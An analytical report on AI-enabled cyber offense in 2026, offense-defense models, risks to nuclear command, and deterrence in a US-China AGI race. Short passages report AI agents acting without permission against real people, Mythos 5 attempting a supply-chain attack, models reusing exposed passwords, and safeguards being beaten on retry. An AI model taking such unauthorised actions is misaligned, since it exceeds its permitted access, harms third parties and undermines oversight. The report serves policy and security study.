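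### From April to December

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day flaws (flaws that the software's developers do not know about and so have not repaired), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

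Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first. Its partners in Project Glasswing included Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. In June, Anthropic reported that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October it set up three levels of access to its strongest models for security professionals who qualify.

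Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such models on "ranges", simulated networks for them to attack. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of its ten runs. A newer version managed six out of ten, and also solved a range that simulates an industrial control system in three runs out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The industrial result matters more for deterrence, because such systems run power stations and waterworks.

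AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges had a vulnerable path built in for the model to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had no planted way in. AISI published results for three OpenAI models on 1 December. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

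| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The missing safeguards matter little for judging what a government could do, since it might get a version without them or train its own model. The lack of defenders matters more, because an intruder in a military network has to avoid notice, perhaps for months, and the test did not measure whether the models could do this.

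Other tests found clearer limits. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "hard" challenges on real software and hardware in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, but none in the top "elite" category. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which nine leading models all failed to exploit a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. This is compatible with Anthropic's results because a model that misses most flaws can still find thousands if it searches enough code. But an attacker who needs a way into one particular system may not find one.

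### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI lasted about three weeks. On 30 April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4 percent on AISI's hardest set of short tasks, against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these abilities are a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, any company whose models keep improving at programming will probably reach the same level, even if it isn't trying to build a hacking tool.

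China was further behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier American ones. The better one was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. It matched an American model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on The Last Ones, a cyber range. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

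Neither Chinese model matched Mythos Preview. Another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models in a joint British and American assessment that AISI published in July. If the estimated lag of four to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, a Chinese equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how fast open models will repeat April's jump. AISI had published no test of a newer Chinese model by late October, so whether or when China has caught up is unknown.

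According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months means the leader's models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the follower's can.

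A rival can also avoid any lag by using the leader's own model. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that Claude had carried out almost entirely by itself, and blamed a Chinese state-backed group. Safeguards have improved since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests that try to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But about one request in twelve still gets through, and an attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

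### What the two governments are known to have done

The clearest American action has been to restrict access to AI models. Anthropic had been discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials since the spring. The government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By October the company was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved security professionals. In June the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months.

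Most of the evidence about China concerns spying. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and uses the report to call for faster investment, so this is more a lead than an established fact. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's top intelligence official has voiced concern about American AI models.

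None of this shows that China uses AI for hacking more than the United States does, because Western companies find and report Chinese intrusions much more often than American ones. No public evidence shows either government using these models against the other's military networks, but a successful operation would be secret.

### Why more searching could eventually help defenders

Attackers and defenders both look for software flaws, so a better search tool could help either side more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that it helps attackers at first and defenders later. The paper compares the problem to walling off a border. Half a wall is of little use because an attacker can go through any gap, so completing the wall far more than doubles its usefulness.

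For software, suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds a fraction *a* of them, and the defender finds and repairs a fraction *d*. A flaw is usable only if the attacker has found it and the defender has missed it, so on average

usable flaws = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*).

If both sides find the same fraction *f* of the flaws, a system with 100 flaws has 100 × *f* × (1 − *f*) usable ones.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds and repairs | Usable flaws out of 100 |
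|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 |

At first, extra searching mostly turns up flaws that the other side hasn't noticed, so the attacker gains. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds. But even when both sides find 90 percent, the attacker still has an average of nine ways in, the same as at 10 percent, and one may be enough. The average doesn't fall to one until both sides find about 99 percent.

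In the last two rows, attackers might have 45 usable flaws if they get a new tool first, but only five if defenders get it first. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing. A short lead is valuable if defenders use the time to repair their software.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the best research available in 2019 roughly supported this for human experts, who rarely found the same flaws. Two AI systems with similar training may find many more flaws in common, which would help the defender. If each side finds 50 flaws and 40 of them are the same, the attacker is left with 10 usable flaws instead of the 25 expected if discoveries were independent.

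The model also leaves out the flaws in new code, which programmers, and now AI, write every day. Suppose new code adds 20 flaws a year and the defender finds and repairs half of all the flaws present each year. The number left after each round of repairs settles at 20, or at about two if the defender repairs 90 percent. Good tools can therefore keep the number low but never bring it to zero. Some Glasswing partners also use Mythos Preview to check software before its release, which should reduce the number of new flaws.

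Slow repair is a bigger problem at present. When Anthropic published its technical account, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, according to Mostly Serious. If each side finds 90 of 100 flaws but the defender has repaired only 1 percent of those it found, the attacker has about 89 usable flaws, compared with nine if the defender had repaired them all. The 1 percent figure dates from the first weeks, and the share must have risen since. Even so, Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them.

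After a developer publishes a repair, every user still has to install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the December results by urging organisations to install repairs within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Armed forces will struggle to work that fast. They keep equipment for decades, and changing a weapon's software usually means testing the weapon again. Until 2019, the American system for sending nuclear orders used eight-inch floppy disks and a computer from the 1970s. Such a machine is hard to reach from outside because it isn't on the internet, but an intruder who gets in, perhaps through a supplier or a maintenance laptop, will find all its old flaws still there. Better search tools then help only the attacker. If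 *d* is zero, raising *a* from 10 to 90 percent raises the number of usable flaws from 10 to 90.

### Whether defenders are gaining

Defenders are finding and fixing many more flaws than before. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic prepares broader Claude Mythos release after Project Glasswing security push*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn.

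The evidence on attacks is less encouraging. In September and again in early November, British officials said they had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws. But on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers were using cheap open models and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The two findings are compatible if attackers are using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster and in more places, but are not yet using many newly discovered flaws.

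Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation does not cover attacks of this kind, because it includes only flaws the defender has not found. An organisation that ignores a patch for a year gains nothing when its supplier finds flaws faster. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. One likely reason is that a defender's AI agent can shut down a hospital's computers by mistake, while an attacker loses little from a failed attempt.

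Large software companies may therefore already have reached the point where more searching for vulnerabilities helps them, while hospitals, local utilities and old weapons are still far from it. For the best-defended organisations, the evidence from 2026 is consistent with RAND's suggestion that AI might eventually favour defenders, but it doesn't show when this might happen for others.

### Intrusions into nuclear command and warning

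The United States and China spy on each other's military networks, and an intruder who can spy on a network can often disrupt it too. If Chinese technicians found American code in their early-warning system, they might not be able to tell whether it was meant to monitor the system or to disable it just before an attack.

The same discovery would be more alarming in a crisis. Suppose American spies place such code in 20 percent of ordinary months and 90 percent of months before a real attack. If Chinese officers initially put the chance of an attack at 0.1 percent, finding the code should raise their estimate to about 0.4 percent. If they start at 5 percent because of a crisis over Taiwan, it should rise to 19 percent. AI could weaken this signal by making intrusions routine. If such code were present in 60 percent of ordinary months, finding it during the crisis would raise the estimate only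 to about 7 percent. The officers would panic less, but they might miss a real warning.

Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology argue, in an article described by China Brief, that AI could paralyse nuclear weapons systems so quickly that leaders feel pressure to use the weapons first. Leaders would have little time to find out who was responsible. The danger is greatest for a country that plans to launch on warning, because if its sensors suddenly fail, it may have only minutes to decide whether hackers or missiles are the cause.

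Chinese analysts also point to reported American efforts under Presidents Bush and Obama to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme with cyberattacks. They recommend backup networks and systems that are harder for outsiders to map. These steps would improve stability as well as security, because a government that can still communicate after losing one network has less reason to act quickly. Chinese writers expect AI to help each side find and repair its own weaknesses, which could lead to a continuing race between attack and defence.

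An intrusion might also come from someone other than the rival government. Chinese experts worry that terrorists or a third country could use AI to set nuclear powers against each other. An intrusion could also come from an AI agent acting without permission. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AISI discovered that agents had done this, taking sustained action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

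If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese military network without being instructed to, Washington could truthfully say that it had not ordered an attack. A channel for reporting AI incidents would let Washington say so quickly, but this would help only if Beijing believed the denial.

### Why a cyber lead is hard to use as a threat

Lonergan's point about secrecy applies especially to cyber operations. A country can parade a missile without making it less effective, but if it shows a rival how it would break into a network, the rival can fix the vulnerability.

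Anthropic used a partial solution when it announced Mythos Preview. For flaws that nobody had repaired yet, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once the document is public, anyone can check that the two match. This let the company prove later that it had known about a flaw in April. A government could do the same, but it could prove its knowledge only by revealing the flaw, which would soon make the flaw useless. A record of such proofs might build a reputation for skill, but it could not show that the government has a way into a given network today.

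AI may make it easier for states to demonstrate their cyber capabilities. A state that needed a year to find one good flaw would be reluctant to use it up in a demonstration. If a model can find a new way into a hardened network in a day for a few hundred dollars, the state can reveal one and still credibly claim to have others. AISI's December results already show Beijing roughly what American models can do, without exposing any real network. But a general reputation is a vague threat, and a Chinese leader might reasonably doubt that success against a simulated company would carry over to the networks of China's missile force.

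Faster repairs could also make crises more dangerous. A government with secret access to an enemy's air defences might once have expected that access to last for years. If the enemy's AI could find and repair the flaw any week, the government would have a reason to use its access before losing it. This first-strike advantage would grow as both sides became better at finding flaws.

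## The race to artificial general intelligence

American and Chinese companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive work. That work includes designing weapons, breaking into networks and improving AI itself, so the country that leads in AGI could also lead in many military technologies. Superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly all of this work. Some strategists expect the first country to build it to dominate every other country, which is the strongest form of the first-mover advantage hypothesis. If the country that is behind believes this, it may have a reason to attack before its rival builds superintelligence.

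### How a lead of months could become dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote this in *The Manhattan Trap* as an example of the argument for racing, which they then criticise.

The argument depends on feedback. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run thousands of copies around the clock to build a better model, which does research faster still. If this made American AI research ten times as fast, and China reached the same point seven months later, the United States would in the meantime make as much progress as it once made in 70 months, or nearly six years.

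For such a lead to bring military dominance, four things have to be true:

1. AI speeds up AI research greatly and within a short time.
2. The rival cannot copy the results or catch up by its own efforts.
3. The leader can turn better software into military power before the rival responds.
4. That power can overcome the rival's nuclear weapons.

### AI that does AI research

The evidence for the first premise became stronger in 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. METR reported, also in November, that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months.

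In February, Pruet and colleagues still considered it an open question whether AI could make the kind of unexpected discovery that upsets a military balance. They thought the case that AI will substantially advance science was getting stronger, but found very few measurements of that effect. Even with very capable AI, discoveries about engines or materials would need physical experiments, which are slow.

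AI's research ability is still uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Epoch AI found in November that none of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task drawn from its own work. The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. If AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up only about 3.6 times. A seven-month lead would then equal about 25 months of progress at the old pace, compared with 70 if all the work were ten times as fast.

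*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays published by RAND, contains differing forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed that armed forces and economies would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Progress in 2026 makes Mueller's date look late, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly armed forces could use AGI.

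### Catching up by copying or theft

Judging by public models, the second premise looks weak, since the best Chinese ones have been only about seven months behind. But the true gap may be larger. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies need access to a model's outputs to distil it, so a government that kept its best AI secret would deny them one of the easiest ways to catch up.

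Theft would still be possible. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the secret Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Very strict security might drive away talented researchers and concentrate the work in a few places, where one attack could do more damage.

A stolen model would not give China full parity, because China has fewer chips to run it on. If the United States has five times as much computing capacity, as Epoch AI's 2025 survey suggested, it could run roughly five copies for every one China ran. Nobody knows how much this advantage would matter. Pruet and colleagues ask whether even a tenfold advantage in computing would lead to decisively faster scientific discovery, and regard this as one of the main uncertainties about AI and national power.

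### Weapons take longer than software

The political scientist James Fearon notes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even if AGI invented an excellent drone swarm, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of details and retrain military units. They would also disagree about many of those decisions, and more intelligence does not remove conflicts of interest. Current American programmes show the same delays. The Replicator programme missed its target for drones by a wide margin, and the first of the planned radar satellites will not fly until 2028.

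Long building times also limit the advantage of a short lead. If both countries need three years to build a new weapon and China starts seven months later, the United States will have the weapon to itself for only seven months. A faster American design process could produce a better weapon in the meantime, but that weapon would also take time to build. To stay dominant, the United States would have to use its brief monopoly to stop China from finishing its own weapon.

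Cyber operations are the main exception, since a new model can start attacking networks as soon as it has access to them. Fearon thinks a large cyber advantage could greatly strengthen one side's conventional forces in the short run if it let that side disable the other's communications while protecting its own. But the victim would repair its networks, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly with physical force. The third premise is therefore more plausible for a surprise attack during a war than for lasting dominance.

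### What nuclear weapons would still protect

Fearon argues mainly against the fourth premise. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Despite its superiority in almost everything else, the United States has not been able to make North Korea give those weapons up. Fearon expects AGI to leave China at least as well protected.

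AGI would remove that protection only if it made possible a near-perfect strike on China's nuclear forces or a near-perfect defence against them. Earlier evidence on AI-assisted searches suggests that a disarming strike would be very hard. If missile defences became excellent, a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its opponent's territory or send them into harbours on underwater drones. Fearon cites Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, as a partial response to American missile defence. Fearon's colleague Andrew Lim suggests that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

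Some of these responses would be dangerous in themselves. A bomb hidden in a foreign city might be stolen or go off by accident, and its discovery could start a war. The responses would also take time, and a very sudden advance might not leave enough. The leading country could not rehearse a disarming attack, so even with a very capable AI it could only guess at its chance of success.

Nuclear weapons offer less protection for a country's less vital interests. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more. Taiwan is a hard case because both countries care a great deal about it. If China got AGI first and used it to target American bases and ships, it might take the island without threatening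 American cities. The first-mover claim is therefore much stronger for regional wars than for world domination.

### When the lagging state has reason to attack

Pruet and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could improve. In the gradual case, more computing power brings steady gains. In the abrupt case, abilities jump once a model passes some threshold, and a small lead may become decisive. They imagine two countries, one of which is permanently behind and must choose between waiting and trying to cripple the leader's AI. That country has little reason to attack if gains are gradual, but much more if they are abrupt.

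A standard model of war as failed bargaining, which Fearon helped to develop in the 1990s, shows why. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 to each, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting a war, whoever wins. The lagging state has a 0.5 chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to it.

If the lagging state's chance of winning falls to 0.1 later, the leader's rises to 0.9, and a war is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the leader. The leader will not accept a settlement that gives it less than 0.8, so the lagging state can get at most 0.2, which is half of what fighting now is worth to it.

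| | Gradual gains | Abrupt gains |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging state's chance of winning now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its chance of winning later | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value to it of fighting now | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Best settlement it could get later | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reason to attack now? | No, if it expects at least 0.4 | Yes |

In general, the lagging state has a clear reason to attack when its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.2 here. If the drop is smaller, a later settlement could give it at least as much as attacking now, although the leader might bargain for a larger share.

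In the abrupt case, going to war now would give the leader only 0.4, and both sides would prefer an agreement that permanently gave the lagging state 0.5. But the lagging state knows that the leader will have no reason to keep that promise once it is much stronger. The Americans who proposed preventive war around 1950 had a similar worry about the growing Soviet arsenal.

But the attacker has to see the change coming. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney notes that very fast progress might take China by surprise, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. The danger is greatest in between, when the advance takes months or a few years.

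Small differences in software might also have abrupt effects without any new weapons. Pruet and colleagues give an example from military planning, in which an attractive change to supply routes might turn out badly only six moves later. Software that looks eight moves ahead could set this trap for an opponent whose software looks only five ahead. They also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary elsewhere. AI's sudden improvement at hacking during 2026 fits that description.

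Leaders' beliefs are what matter, since nobody can measure these probabilities. Mueller argues that fear of a rival's AGI could lead to an attack even if that AGI would never have worked as a weapon. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that gives this some support. Participants played senior American national security officials responding to an AGI crisis, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive responses. This is weak evidence of how real officials would act, but it suggests that claims about dominance can be dangerous even when they are wrong.

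### Why sabotage is more tempting than war

The war losses of 0.1 in the calculation might describe a limited conventional war. If each side lost twice the value of the stake in a nuclear war, fighting now would be worth 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which is worse than giving up everything in dispute. A rational government would not start a nuclear war to stop a rival's AI unless it expected something close to destruction if it held back.

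Sabotage involves far smaller losses. Suppose an operation to damage American data centres has a 30 percent chance of success and would lose China 0.02 of the stake, including the effects of ordinary retaliation. If it succeeded, China's chance of winning later would fall to 0.4 instead of 0.1, which would raise its best settlement from 0.2 to 0.5. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, which exceeds the loss of 0.02, so the operation is worth trying even though it will probably fail.

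With the same numbers, sabotage stops being worthwhile if it has more than about a 4 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. If the harm from nuclear war were ten times the stake, even a 0.7 percent chance would be too much. A cautious government might therefore avoid blowing up a data centre but still try to corrupt its software.

An attacker who expects to remain anonymous is also hard to deter. A missile strike would be easy to trace, but Mueller notes that a cyberattack or a bribed employee might not be. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI may not deter it either. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a country losing the race might gladly accept the loss of its own AI to eliminate a rival's more advanced one.

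### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). No state would try to gain sole control of superintelligence, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

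The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other. MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial, because it would stop a project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened.

Delaney ranks the possible forms of attack by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, followed by covert sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables. Frequent assassinations of leading researchers come next, then missile strikes on data centres and power grids. Nuclear attacks are the most extreme, and include explosions high above the United States that would damage electronics across much of the country. China would probably begin with milder attacks, which would leave time to negotiate.

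Delaney also breaks the argument into three claims, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons would still protect China |
| China's attacks then delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation |
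| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or move its AI underground |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. They are personal judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 percent, while lowering each by ten gives 15 percent. Still, the calculation shows that MAIM can fail at several points even if each step is more likely than not to succeed.

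China needs to know how close the United States is to superintelligence. Delaney thinks Chinese spies could probably follow American progress because American companies' security is imperfect. But he also says many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, so they might misjudge the data even if they see it. Large data centres are easy to find, but outsiders cannot easily see what happens inside them, and the most powerful internal models are secret.

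Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that MAIM's threats would be credible. He also sees no obvious point at which a rival should attack, because a company can enlarge its training runs a little at a time, whereas a nuclear strike is a clear event. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russian pilots do not know exactly when NATO would shoot down an intruding aircraft, but they would probably take more risks if they knew it never would. Vague threats help discourage rivals from gradually testing limits, but they also make a mistaken attack more likely.

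A Chinese attack on data centres on American soil might bring fierce retaliation. These data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on them as the start of a larger war. But the American public cares much less about AI dominance than about avoiding nuclear war, which could make a settlement possible. China would probably have to limit its own AI too, since Washington is unlikely to accept attacks from a country that keeps racing to build more advanced AI.

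China may also have a simpler reason to hold back from sabotage. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy it and apply it better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If the distillation of American models is as widespread as US agencies claim, it fits the strategy of copying, and China would lose a source of learning by destroying those models. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason for sabotage than China because it has less chance of competing in AI.

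### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build it are also reasons not to race. They accept two assumptions for the sake of argument: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

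On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the project. The United States could avoid an attack if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the power stations, chips and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, which would leave no spare time for safety.

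The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system strong enough to defeat China's armed forces could also threaten the United States. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop and test ways of controlling each new system. Racing also adds pressure to skip those tests.

The third danger is that the project could end American democracy, which it was meant to defend. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, perhaps one company or a small part of the government, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. Courts and elections might not restrain them.

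Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected value of 10*q* and racing has an expected value of 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. With these numbers, holding back is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent.

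The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 assigned to racing alone. If a lone racer got 9, the required chance would rise to 50 percent. At 12, each side would prefer to race whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma that Katzke and Futerman say does not apply. People who believe in a decisive first-mover advantage will choose a high payoff. Katzke and Futerman counter that war, loss of control and the loss of democracy make winning much less attractive than it looks.

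Another of their examples shows how distrust can still lead to a race. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, but that holding back leaves a 20 percent chance of China building it first. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. That choice makes sense only while the risk of China building it first is larger than the risk of losing control, and reliable ways to check on China could reduce the risk of China being first.

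### Root's games of mutual sabotage

Root (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models a single encounter where the United States and China can cooperate or sabotage each other. Both would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

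The following payoffs, in which the American result comes first, are illustrative and show the structure of such a game.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging instead of 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging instead of 0 by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 1 each, when they would each get 3 if both cooperated.

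Root then adds repeated encounters, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and powerful new weapons from AGI breakthroughs, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated encounters is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating in the next encounter. But the threat of punishment deters little if a breakthrough might settle the contest first.

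Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to other actors, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the illustrative game, suppose any sabotage creates a shared danger that lowers each side's payoff by 2. A lone saboteur then gets 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Mutual sabotage gives each side −1, which is still better than the −2 a country gets if it cooperates while the other sabotages it. This makes the game a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's.

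Root's optimism and pessimism therefore depend on how the two governments see the shared danger. If either thinks AGI is safe and that sabotage will still have few drawbacks, the model predicts sabotage. None of the payoffs come from observed behaviour, so the models identify which beliefs would lead to cooperation but not how likely cooperation is.

### Preparing to survive a bad outcome

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever develops it first. In the Cold War, "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it and still being able to respond. The strategy calls for making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. It does not require the United States to win the race or slow it down.

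Both parts weaken the reasons to attack in the earlier calculations. If spare data centres and better security cut the chance of successful sabotage from 30 to 5 percent, the expected gain from sabotage falls from 0.09 to 0.015, which is less than the 0.02 loss from attempting it. If a country could soon counter a rival's new weapons, its chance of winning a war would fall less, and it would have less reason to attack first. Another RAND paper suggests that the ability to cope with AI accidents could become a national advantage as such accidents become more common.

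The strategy conflicts with MAIM. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work might keep data centres in remote areas and avoid the best cybersecurity, so that rivals could monitor a dangerous project and stop it without missiles. Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, want the American AI industry to be hard to stop. Cold War experience partly supports them, since vulnerable bombers and missiles tempted each side to strike first. But a nuclear force can deter without growing, whereas a well-protected AI project might keep improving until it threatened the rival. Resilience is therefore most reassuring when both countries have it and neither expects the other to make a sudden leap.

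Protecting the industry would also be expensive. Mueller points out that a country pays for protection before it knows whether anyone will attack, and strict security can slow research. An attacker needs only one weak point, perhaps a power station or a supplier, so protecting most of the industry may not be enough.

### The case for racing to win

Supporters of racing reply that the United States can decide to slow down but cannot make China do the same. If superintelligence would be decisive and China might build it in secret, restraint could leave the United States unable to resist China. They also think a world led by democracies would be freer. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In September 2026 he called for a slowdown, but he opposes a general pause.

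A large lead could also make AI safer. A company two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault, which a company only two months ahead may not dare to do. This is a good argument for having a lead, but only if the leading country uses the extra time instead of continuing to race. A large lead is also the kind most likely to frighten a rival into attacking.

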